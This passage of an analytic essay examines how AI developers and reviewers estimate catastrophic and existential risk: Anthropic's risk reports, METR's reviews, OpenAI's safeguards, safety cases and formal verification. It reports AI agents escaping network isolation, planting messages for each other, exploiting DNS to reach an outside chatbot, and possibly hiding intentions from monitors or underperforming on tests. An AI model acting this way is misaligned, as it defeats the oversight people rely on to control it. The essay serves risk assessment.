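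A temporary prohibition addresses many of the objections on both sides. New types of airliner may not carry passengers until regulators certify them, and few people regard that as a ban on aviation. A similar rule for AI would put the burden of proof on the developer, and would delay the benefits rather than lose them permanently. However, governments would have to agree on what counts as proof, and a country that stopped its own developers would gain little safety if developers elsewhere carried on.

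### Calculating the chance of losing control

In May 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark called on companies trying to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to calculate the probability that they will lose control of it, rather than rely on feeling confident. He named this probability the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the work on the first atomic bomb. Some of the bomb's designers had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. According to the writer Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959, he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of this had been above about three in a million.

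Tegmark and three colleagues at MIT began the calculation in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which studied how well weaker AI models can supervise stronger ones in games that involve deception or persuasion. They estimated that oversight would succeed at most about 52% of the time when the stronger system was 400 points ahead on the rating scale used in chess, a gap at which the stronger player would normally score about 91%. To get from failures in these games to a probability of losing control, a developer would also have to estimate how often the stronger system would try to escape, whether other safeguards would stop it, and whether people could regain control afterwards. There is very little evidence on any of these, and Tegmark's own estimate of about 90% relies on assumptions that many experts would dispute.

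Publishing such estimates would still be useful, because outsiders could see the assumptions and argue about them. But Compton, in Buck's account, also named the highest risk he would accept before he knew the calculated risk, which Tegmark's proposal does not require. A developer who calculates first and chooses a limit afterwards can call almost any result acceptable. Compton's limit was loose by some standards; with today's population, it is 240 times the one-in-80-million limit.

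## What AI developers' risk reports measure

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments but doesn't specify how to express the results. Anthropic rates each risk in words, such as "low". OpenAI and Google DeepMind mainly describe the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they use. Anyone comparing these risks with an industrial limit, such as one in 5,000 a year, first has to work out what the developers measured.

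### Anthropic's case for "low" risk

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's AI models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They called this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic still rated it "very low" in its *Risk Report* (February 2026). The company raised the rating to "low" in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

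The August report covers AI models up to July 15, including Model 2, which Anthropic used internally and did not plan to release. It assesses misalignment, AI that automates research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. An AI model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic's argument about misalignment has eight main claims, six of which do most of the work:

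| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| Models have strong abilities to act covertly | Unlikely |
| Harm from misalignment the company knows about | Expected harm is low |
| Severe misalignment in all situations that nobody has found | Very unlikely |
| Harm from severe misalignment that appears only in some situations and that nobody has found | Expected harm is low |
| Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from known or situation-dependent misalignment | Likely |
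| Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from undiscovered misalignment in all situations | Somewhat likely |

"Expected harm" here is expected loss without the number, so it can't distinguish between risks like activities A and B either.

Anthropic supports the "very unlikely" claim with four arguments. It concludes that hidden misalignment is "unlikely" from its experience with earlier AI models, and separately from tests of the finished models in question. Experiments with training designed to produce misalignment and a review of how the company trained the models each lead it to conclude that hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

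These arguments reinforce each other less if they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose "unlikely" means a 20% chance and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%. If an analyst starts from even odds and the four arguments are independent, together they reduce the chance of hidden misalignment to about 1.8%. If a model that was good at hiding its aims would have produced the same evidence in all four cases, the chance stays near 20%. Anthropic lists one such shared cause among its report's limitations: models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. That would weaken the test results and probably also the good record of earlier models, which came partly from similar tests.

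The last line of the table matters because safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to stop a catastrophe of this kind. If that means a 60% chance, safeguards would fail 40% of the time, and the chance of hidden misalignment that they would not contain is 0.7% in the first case and 8% in the second. The model would also have to attempt a catastrophe and be capable of causing one, so neither figure is the probability of a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities.

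Another claim is that Anthropic's "threat modeling is sufficient", which in effect means that the list of scenarios has no important gaps. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the core threats don't include cyberattacks, although cybersecurity incidents were the reason for the higher misalignment rating.

### What "low" could mean

A verbal rating leaves a lot of room for interpretation. The researcher in the CBS News headline about a chance of more than 10% was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had been an internal reviewer of the 2025 pilot report. His estimate was for human extinction within a decade, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). At a constant rate, 10% over a decade is about 1% a year or 0.09% a month.

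The two judgements are compatible. Hubinger's covers every company's AI, including systems that don't exist yet, while the August report covers one company's models at one date. "Low" could also describe very different risks: one person could use it for 0.09% a month, which adds up to a 10% chance of extinction over the decade, and another for a risk 1,000 times smaller.

Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic considers both absolute risk and marginal risk, which is the risk one company adds given what everyone else is doing. Marginal risk has the same baseline problem as a limit on added risk, because each company can add little risk while the total is high.

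The case for describing risk in words is much the same as the case for coarse bands, since nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI model would try to escape human control. But claims made in words are also hard to test. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims are too "high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove, and that no company's claims cover all the main questions about losing control of AI. She thinks outsiders should spend less effort checking the claims and more on producing evidence, because the science is too immature for a straightforward audit. For instance, training may have taught AI models to do well on tests of alignment without making them any safer.

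### The reviews by METR

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's assessments since the pilot. It has usually agreed with the rating, but often for different reasons than Anthropic's.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted that the risk was very low, partly because the models were not very capable. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was more critical of the February 2026 report's claim that the risk from automated research was very low. According to this review, the finding about what the models could do depended mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Even if all 16 had answered "no" when asked whether AI could do their work, the calculation behind the rule of three would allow up to 17% of all staff to answer "yes", assuming a random sample and honest, well-calibrated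 answers.

METR (2026) also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field of research.

The August claim about misalignment got a similar response. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training worked well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than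 the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version.

The doubt about detection is the most damaging of these points, because a finding of "low" is weaker evidence when a high risk is more likely to be missed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the true risk is high. A finding of "low" reduces that chance to about 1% if a high risk would be detected 90% of the time, but only to about 5% if it would be detected half the time.

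An argument that risk is low because models have limited capabilities also goes out of date as AI improves, so a rating of July's models is little evidence about December's. Anthropic acknowledges that capabilities and dangerous tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, and that models may already be better at acting covertly than it believes.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight". They had access only to Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

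A second review, of the August section on automated research, used far more private data. Anthropic had rated this risk as low too, but with less confidence than before. Webull, an investors' news feed, explains that Anthropic's most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning that better models no longer scored noticeably higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by July 15.

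Readers cannot fully check that judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a legitimate safety concern, but outsiders would benefit most from seeing evidence that has more than one plausible interpretation, and METR says much of the redacted evidence does.

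### A safeguard that was switched off

Anthropic's August report also gives some direct evidence about safeguards. The company uses automatic filters to stop its AI models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. It disclosed in the report that these filters did not run on conversations with its contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

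A risk model might assume that such filters miss 1% of dangerous requests, but in those 133 million chats they would have missed all of them. Few contractors are likely to have wanted a biological weapon, so the extra risk may have been small. A nuclear analyst would calculate it anyway, as they would for a broken generator that a plant never needed. Tests of how well the filters work would never have revealed the problem, which was that the filters weren't running.

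### OpenAI's containment figures

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes how the company controls its AI models from training to public release. It follows two containment failures that year. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes both in detail.

In July, during an internal test of hacking skills, AI models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they left messages in a shared store of software components. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The following month, it announced a two-week pause in some training of its newest model. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, by OpenAI, cited early evidence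 that another upcoming model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's highest danger level for cyberattacks.

The second failure came on September 20. An agent in training exploited a misconfigured DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The job stopped after two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, and added blocks in two independent layers.

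OpenAI has since built a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It works even if researchers forgot to put a stop button in their own programs. The delay occurs because the company's computers temporarily store permission checks, and the company is trying to eliminate it.

The 35-second shutdown time is useful to know, but it covers only the period after someone or something orders the shutdown. An agent taking one action per second would take 35 actions during shutdown, but 900 if detection took 15 minutes and 9,000 if it took two and a half hours. OpenAI has used as many as 10,000 agents on a single mathematics problem. At the same speed, they would take 350,000 actions in 35 seconds and nine million in 15 minutes. OpenAI's other change, stopping a job automatically when monitoring detects internet access, may therefore reduce risk more than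 a faster shutdown does, although neither change helps if monitoring misses an escape.

OpenAI also combines its safeguards differently at each stage. During training, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment alone can prevent harm yet. When employees start using a model for ordinary work, the model gains access to the internet and to the company's source code and Slack messages. Isolation then protects much less, so OpenAI has to depend more on alignment, monitoring and automatic filters. A low failure rate during training would not carry over to this stage.

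OpenAI describes its safeguards as "defense in depth", meaning that if one layer fails, another should prevent or limit the damage. The September escape tested two layers in practice, and monitoring worked after isolation had failed. But monitoring and alignment tests can share a weakness. OpenAI notes that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat while reasoning. A model that learned to keep such intentions out of its written reasoning could evade the monitor and also look better aligned in tests.

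An analyst could treat the incidents as precursors to a catastrophe. If containment failed four times a year, and each failure had a one-in-1,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe, the risk would be about 0.4% a year. OpenAI's response times are relevant to the chance that a failure leads to a catastrophe, but nobody knows how to calculate that chance from them.

### OpenAI's thresholds and safety cases

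OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets capability thresholds called High and Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a model that reaches Critical, this requirement also applies during development. "Sufficiently minimized" doesn't commit OpenAI to any particular level of risk. An internal group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its recommendations, with oversight from a board committee.

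OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets legal requirements. Its severity threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. OpenAI warns that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. An event could therefore count as catastrophic under only one of them.

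OpenAI has also started to work towards safety cases. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of capability. A safety case could include a probability, but it could also consist entirely of qualitative arguments like Anthropic's.

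### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out procedures rather than assessing particular models. Version 3.1, published in April, identifies capability levels at which an AI model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. When a model gets close to one of these levels, the company is supposed to improve security or limit the model's use.

ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that an internal body must approve a written safety case before Google DeepMind can broadly deploy a model. As written, this requirement is firmer than OpenAI's aspiration, but it applies to deployment, while OpenAI's guidelines concern training, when a model can already do harm inside the company. Unlike both companies, Anthropic publishes an overall verdict on risk, which gives critics a specific claim to dispute.

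The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new version's stricter security, which now covers threats from insiders and well-funded criminals. It criticises the governance section as thin, and the framework as a whole for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

Google DeepMind also acknowledges, according to ConductAtlas, that its security measures will be fully effective only if other developers adopt them. For example, suppose five companies have equally dangerous AI models, and each company has an independent 5% chance per year of a theft. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 23%. If one company cuts its own chance to 1%, the overall chance falls only to 19%.

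### Grades for existential safety

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Max Tegmark co-founded, compares developers in its AI Safety Index. An expert panel gives them letter grades in several categories, including "existential safety". Forkast, a trade news site, says this category measures credible controls against large-scale or catastrophic misuse. The industry scored lowest in this category, and no company got above a C-. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The panel criticised leading companies for weakening earlier promises to pause if they approached dangerous thresholds.

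The grades are evidence about preparation, and a broken promise to pause is a good reason to lower a company's grade. But they do not measure how likely a catastrophe is. A company with poor safeguards and a weak AI model may pose less danger than one with better safeguards and a much stronger model, so Anthropic could deserve a higher grade than Mistral and still pose the greater risk. The scale also has no units, so moving from an F to a D+ might halve the risk or hardly change it.

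When grades rest on judgement, experts who disagree about how hard advanced AI is to control will also disagree about what deserves an A, even if they have read the same documents. A panel that can see only published evidence may also confuse good disclosure with good safety. Disclosure can also count against a company. Anthropic disclosed a gap involving contractor chats, and a developer that found the same gap and kept quiet would look safer. The Institute campaigns for stronger limits on AI, so sceptics may also distrust its choice of criteria, though its campaigning alone doesn't make the grades wrong.

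### Probability, time, severity, confidence and totals

The table compares how these documents express the five things a reader would need to know to compare the risk with a numerical limit.

| Document | Probability | Time horizon | Severity | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Words, such as "low" | AI models up to July 15, 2026 | Catastrophic harm | In words; lower than before for automated research | Anthropic's models only |
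| METR's October review | Best guess that the risk is "low" | Same models | Catastrophic harm | In words; doubtful about the evidence | Anthropic's models only |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | None | Stages from training to release, no dates | No range; a separate framework has a minimum | None | None |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | None; uses capability levels | None | "Severe" risks | None | None |
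| AI Safety Index | None; uses letter grades | None | Large-scale or catastrophic misuse | None with the grades | A separate grade for each company |

The last column is the hardest for a single company to fill, because no developer can inspect its rivals' systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came closest to filling it. In a one-month pilot, METR assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the risk of "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without their developer's permission.

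The total risk across companies could look quite different from the individual ratings. If each of the four companies had a 0.5% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, each might call its risk low. If the risks were independent, the chance that at least one company caused a catastrophe would be about 2% a year, or 18% over a decade. If all four had the same undetected flaw, the yearly chance could be as low as 0.5%, but if the AI models discovered a way to evade monitoring, it might then work at every company at once.

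## What a framework for existential safety would measure

A company that manages its ordinary risks well can't necessarily claim existential safety. Carlucci and colleagues note that no risk-management standard for general-purpose AI exists yet, so developers have no agreed list of what such a claim should contain. The gaps in today's risk models and developers' reports suggest six quantities that a framework would measure.

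| Quantity | How to measure it today | Where measurement fails |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each irreversible endpoint | Expert forecasts, and risk models that estimate each stage | There are no past cases to check them against |
| Risk accumulated over time and across developers | Add up yearly estimates from every developer | Developers cannot inspect each other's systems |
| Share of risk outside the listed scenarios | Compare lists from separate teams, and count incidents nobody had listed | Teams share blind spots, and severe incidents are rare |
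| Shared causes of barrier failure | Test the barriers together | Joint failures may be too rare to appear in tests |
| Ability to detect, halt and recover | Timed drills | Nobody can rehearse recovery from a global collapse |
| Strength of the evidence | Record who tested what, on which version and when | A grade for evidence is not a probability |

### Endpoints that nobody can reverse

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes three irreversible endpoints: extinction, a collapse that survivors can never reverse, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. A report should give a separate probability for each, because a fall in more common losses could otherwise hide a rise in the risk of any of them. Readers can't add the three probabilities to get the chance of at least one endpoint, because the endpoints overlap. If the yearly probabilities were 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5%, the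 chance of at least one would be between 0.5% and 0.8%.

Forecasts of large death tolls are a poor substitute for forecasts of extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, a literature review, concludes that threats from outside humanity are extremely unlikely to wipe us out. It finds far more uncertainty about threats that people create, and finds it doubtful that even nuclear war or a pandemic could plausibly kill everyone. We can therefore infer little about extinction from an expert's estimate of a 2% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity.

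Permanent loss of influence is harder still to measure because it has no death toll. Researchers could at least track whether people could still regain lost influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* mentions decision rights, the option of replacing an AI system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A government could test whether it can still replace an AI system by running a tax office without AI for a week. Failing the test would not establish the probability of permanent loss, but worsening results over repeated tests would be a warning.

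### Origin, spread and elimination

In 2020 Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, split the route to extinction into stages. Something has to start causing damage, the damage has to grow to a global scale, and then it has to finish off the whole species. People can prevent the catastrophe, respond before it spreads, or survive it and rebuild. The probability of extinction is

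p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that a catastrophe starts, g is the probability that it becomes global if it starts, and e is the probability that it causes extinction if it becomes global.

Suppose an engineered virus has a 10% chance of causing an outbreak this century, an outbreak has a 20% chance of becoming a global catastrophe, and a global catastrophe has a 1% chance of ending in extinction. Then p is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.01, or one in 5,000.

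Halving c, g or e halves p, the risk of extinction. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors therefore advise planners to ask which of the three they can halve most often, not how many percentage points each measure removes. Cutting c by half a percentage point, from 10% to 9.5%, lowers the risk of extinction by 5%, while cutting e by the same amount, from 1% to 0.5%, lowers it by 50%. A large budget should usually cover all three defences, because the cheapest improvements to any one of them run out. Asteroids are an exception because a large impact does global damage almost at once. This puts g close to 1, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids or securing food.

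For AI, e could be much higher than for a virus. A virus reaches an isolated island only if someone carries it there, whereas an AI system that was trying to kill everyone could search for survivors. If e were 50% and the other numbers stayed the same, p would be 1%, but nobody knows whether 50% is close to right.

The formula also shows that a developer can measure little of the risk alone. Most of the tests and safeguards in developers' reports affect c, while g and e depend more on governments, hospitals and food supplies. A company that reports only on its own AI systems therefore covers roughly one of the three factors.

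An analyst can easily misjudge g and e by forgetting that each assumes the previous defence has failed. An AI system that could defeat prevention would probably also be good at obstructing the response, so its g should be higher than the average across disasters. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider how the defences affect each other. Travel restrictions in a pandemic, for instance, might slow research on a treatment. One disaster can also weaken the defences against another. The deadliest accident in aviation history, for example, was a runway collision at an airport crowded with flights diverted by a terrorist attack elsewhere.

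The formula covers only extinction. People could lose control of their future without a catastrophe reaching every survivor, so loss of control needs a separate estimate.

### Totals and gaps

Because small yearly risks accumulate, a regulator could set a limit on total risk and derive yearly limits from it. Suppose it accepts a 0.1% chance of extinction from AI over a century and divides this equally among five developers and across the years. Each developer may then add a risk of at most one in 500,000 a year. This works whether or not the developers' risks are linked, because the sum of their probabilities never understates the combined probability of the risks counted. The regulator must still know how many developers there will be, since a sixth with the same allowance would raise the permitted total above 0.1%.

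Estimating the risk outside the listed scenarios (the leak term) is harder because, as Jackson and colleagues note, nobody can bound the ways general-purpose AI might fail. A rough check is to use the method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, and see how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose one team lists 40 scenarios and another, working separately, lists 30, with 20 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, so its 30 are probably about half of all scenarios. That implies a total of about 60, of which the teams have found 50 and missed about 10. Ten is probably too low, because teams that read the same papers overlook the same things. The method also doesn't measure how much risk the missing scenarios carry, and one of them could be the worst.

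If barriers may fail together, developers need to test them jointly and list everything they share, such as a cloud provider or a manager who can switch them all off.

### Time to notice and stop

Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control inside a company as the inability to "constrain, audit, reverse, or halt" changes made by AI in time to prevent serious harm. A framework would therefore measure the time until the harm becomes serious, minus the time people take to notice the problem, decide what to do and stop it. OpenAI's 35-second halt time covers only the last of these steps.

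The average time to stop an escaped agent can be misleading. Suppose an agent needs an hour to do serious harm. In nine drills out of ten, the company stops it in 15 minutes, but in the tenth it takes three hours. The average is 31.5 minutes, which is less than an hour, yet in one drill out of ten the agent would have had time to do serious harm. A useful report would give the slowest times as well as the average.

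Delay matters most when damage causes further damage. If the damage doubles every ten minutes, a half-hour delay makes it eight times as large. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend keeping response teams ready at all times and making sure that the disaster can't disable the response, for example by not storing the plan for a power cut on a computer.

Recovery needs its own tests, because a company that is good at stopping agents may be bad at undoing what they did. Engineers can practise restoring software from backups, but no drill can show whether survivors of a global catastrophe would rebuild.

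### Grading the evidence

A probability of one in a million could come from decades of records or from one person's guess. Srivastava proposes labelling each piece of evidence with its status, its level of independence, its expiry date and the exact version of the system it describes. If a developer gives an agent a new tool, only the evidence that depends on the old tools lapses. An unresolved claim never counts as safe. Irreversible harm stays in the strictest class regardless of safeguards, so a developer cannot use an untested safeguard to avoid scrutiny.

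Touzet and colleagues describe a scale by Paté-Cornell that runs from level 0, where analysts have only identified a hazard, to level 5. Levels 1 to 5 require, in order, a worst case, plausible upper bounds, a best estimate, a full exceedance curve, and a family of curves that shows how confident the analysts are. A report that names dangers but gives no numbers is at level 0. For extinction, even a defensible upper bound, at level 2, would be an achievement.

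### Guarantees for unacceptable events

Touzet and colleagues want developers to combine such estimates with deterministic guarantees that a system stays safe under stated conditions, however unlikely those conditions are. Nuclear regulators already use both. In a deterministic analysis, engineers choose a short list of severe accidents, such as a broken pipe that drains a reactor's coolant, and assume that the worst possible failure of one safety system happens at the same time. The plant passes only if its emergency cooling still prevents core damage.

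A probabilistic analysis then covers thousands of other accident sequences, using realistic assumptions instead of pessimistic ones. It can find dangerous combinations that are not on the short list. Analysts using deterministic methods had struggled to predict anything like the accident at Three Mile Island.

For AI, the proposal would require proof that a system cannot cause the most severe harms, and estimates of the probability and size of the rest. The estimates would help regulators decide how much to spend on each less severe risk. The proof requirement would prevent anyone from accepting a small chance of extinction in exchange for a large profit.

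The short list is hard to write because nobody can foresee everything that general-purpose AI might do. And nobody can test a catastrophic loss of control by letting one happen. Touzet and colleagues also point out that AI systems may become dangerous enough to need guarantees at about the time they start deliberately doing badly on tests, which would make the probability estimates less reliable.

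The demand that the most severe harms have zero probability goes further than the nuclear example, where a reactor that survives a broken pipe and one failed safety system might still melt down if two safety systems fail. A guarantee of zero probability leaves the remaining risk in its assumptions, where people can examine it. This is an improvement, and some such guarantees are possible now. In Srivastava's example, a server rejects any refund above a limit, whatever the AI model writes.

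### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-part approach to such guarantees. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

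For an insulin pump controlled by AI, the world model would describe how a patient's blood sugar responds to food and insulin, and the specification would set a minimum blood sugar level. The verifier would have to prove that no sensor reading could lead the pump to give a dose that pushed blood sugar below that level.

Dalrymple and colleagues argued that testing alone could never provide this much confidence. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. They compared AI to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but once engineers understood the theory better, the rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

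The UK's research agency ARIA set up the Safeguarded AI programme, directed by Dalrymple, to put the idea into practice. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the programme later dropped its plan to develop specialised AI for the work because general AI models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the same abilities. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the £18 million set aside for this went into tools for writing and checking proofs instead. The original hope was for a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". By May 2026, Ammann thought timely international agreement on this had become less likely, and the programme was concentrating on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

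Formal proof has a good record in that field. In an earlier US military programme, verified software, including a small operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. *Containment Verification* (2026) applies similar methods to the software between an AI agent and the outside world. The resulting guarantee holds for any output the AI produces, but only within the boundary the proof describes.

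Guarantees for the AI's own behaviour are much further off. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no system that gives formal safety guarantees for an agent's whole plan. On one benchmark, AI models that translated ordinary instructions into a formal planning language got the meaning right only 25% to 34% of the time, so an agent could be proven to obey a rule that nobody intended.

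World models are improving too. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites methods for learning them with a measurable error, which an analyst could in principle account for in the final guarantee. But *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) finds little direct evidence about their safety, and argues that they must be accurate about whatever a particular decision depends on, not just predict well overall.

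The main objection is that a safety proof covers only its model of the world. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes the gaps between a specification, the program that implements it and reality. It adds that even a small AI model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) sets out four conditions for a safety proof to apply to a deployed system, including that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that the system in the proof matches the one in use. It also notes that some safe programs have no proof of their safety, so failure to find a proof doesn't show that a system is dangerous.

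Suppose a proof shows that a laboratory robot will never make any of 400 known dangerous substances. The robot could still make one that nobody has heard of, and people may die even though the proof is correct. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* concludes that we should be extremely sceptical of promises of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

The best reply is Ammann's point that proofs reduce what people have to trust to the specifications and assumptions, which they can then audit. Auditing 400 names is much easier than auditing everything a robot might do. The reply is strongest for small, well-understood systems such as a firewall, and weak for a claim like "this AI will never contribute to human extinction", because the world model would have to include biology, politics and the plans of hostile people. For now, proofs can guarantee particular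 limits on an AI system, and those limits may lower c a lot, but proofs cannot establish existential safety on their own.

### What a safety case adds

Someone has to combine the proofs, tests and forecasts into one argument, usually a safety case. A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this system is safe enough for use in hospitals", and divides it into smaller claims, each with its evidence. Its writers also list defeaters, conditions under which a claim would fail. Readers can then see what the conclusion depends on, which is hard to see from test results alone.

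Touzet and colleagues explain that the builders of a risk model try to find every important way that harm could happen, while the writers of a safety case look for the least evidence that would make a convincing argument. Safety case writers also often replace an untestable claim with a similar testable one. For example, "the AI model will not help terrorists" might become "the AI model fails this laboratory exam". The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has warned that a persuasive argument for safety can conceal failures nobody has examined, and that its writers tend to notice evidence that supports it. She recommends that they try to show that the system is *unsafe*.

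A safety case also needs estimates, because "safe enough" implies a limit on risk. Small doubts about individual claims also add up. If a conclusion depends on ten independent claims, each 99% certain, the chance that all ten are true is about 90%. To be 99.9% confident in the conclusion, the writers would need to be about 99.99% confident in each claim. Some claims could be false without leading to disaster, but the writers would need a risk model to work out which.

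### Objections to the standard

A sceptic could fairly reply that nobody can measure the numbers that matter most. Carlucci and colleagues considered how to quantify the risk of losing control of AI and found that every stage of the process fails. Analysts have no established way to divide a loss of control into steps, no catastrophic cases to count, and no mature tests of what AI systems tend to do.

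This objection is right about the probability of extinction, but much less so about the rest of the list. This month, a company can time its drills, test its barriers together and record the age of its evidence. Where it has no number, it can write "unknown", which cannot count as safe under Srivastava's rule. The objection is then a reason to withhold the label "existentially safe", but not to stop measuring.

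Numbers can also mislead. Touzet and colleagues warn of "quantitative bias", the habit of giving too much weight to figures, especially exact ones. If a company estimates a risk at between one in a billion and one in 10,000, its press office may quote only the one in a billion. Regulators can reduce this danger by requiring ranges, publishing the strength of the evidence next to each one, and comparing the high end with the limit. Like Srivastava, they should also refuse to combine everything into a single score. None of this will stop people from quoting selectively, but replacing the numbers with a word like "low" would hide the same uncertainty.

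The most serious practical complaint is that the standard would stop useful work, because strict controls can greatly reduce what a system accomplishes. In one study that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, safeguards blocked 94% of an AI agent's unsafe actions, but in most settings the agent completed fewer than 5% of its tasks both safely and correctly, because it found other unsafe routes. They call this the "verifier tax". The evidence comes from a single study in a narrow field, so the loss of useful work elsewhere could be much smaller.

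Regulators could avoid most of the disruption by applying the full standard only to AI systems that might plausibly contribute to an irreversible endpoint. A program that schedules trains, for example, would be exempt. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly put the burden of proof on developers above some threshold of risk or capability. The complaint is correct, however, for the most capable systems. No developer can currently give a defensible upper bound on the probability of extinction, so a regulator who insisted on one would stop the development of these systems. Whether that is a fault depends, as with any temporary ban, on factors such as the size of the risk and whether developers elsewhere would stop too.

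### A sample risk profile

Heron is a hypothetical AI agent that plans experiments and orders materials for 500 biology laboratories. Its developer has applied for a one-year licence and submitted this profile.

| Measure | Estimate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, excluding irreversible endpoints | $40 million a year (range $10 million to $200 million) | Good: two years of incident records and an outside review |
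| Expected shortfall, worst 1% of years | $1.5 billion | Fair: a risk model, with expert judgement for the tail |
| Extinction | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 1 million a year | Weak: nine experts' estimates of c, g and e |
| Irreversible collapse | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100,000 a year | Weak: the same nine experts |
| Permanent loss of human influence | Unknown | None, so it does not count as safe |
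| Extinction risk from ten similar systems over 30 years | Up to 0.03% | Weak: assumes the highest estimate above stays the same |
| Risk outside the listed scenarios | 6 of 50 past incidents followed an unlisted route | Fair for minor incidents, none for severe ones |
| Shared causes of barrier failure | No failure of all three barriers in 2,000 joint tests, so up to 0.15%; one cloud provider hosts all three | Good for accidents, weak if Heron tries to evade them |
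| Time to detect and halt | Under 20 minutes in 95 of 100 drills; five hours in the slowest | Good: lapses if Heron gets new tools |
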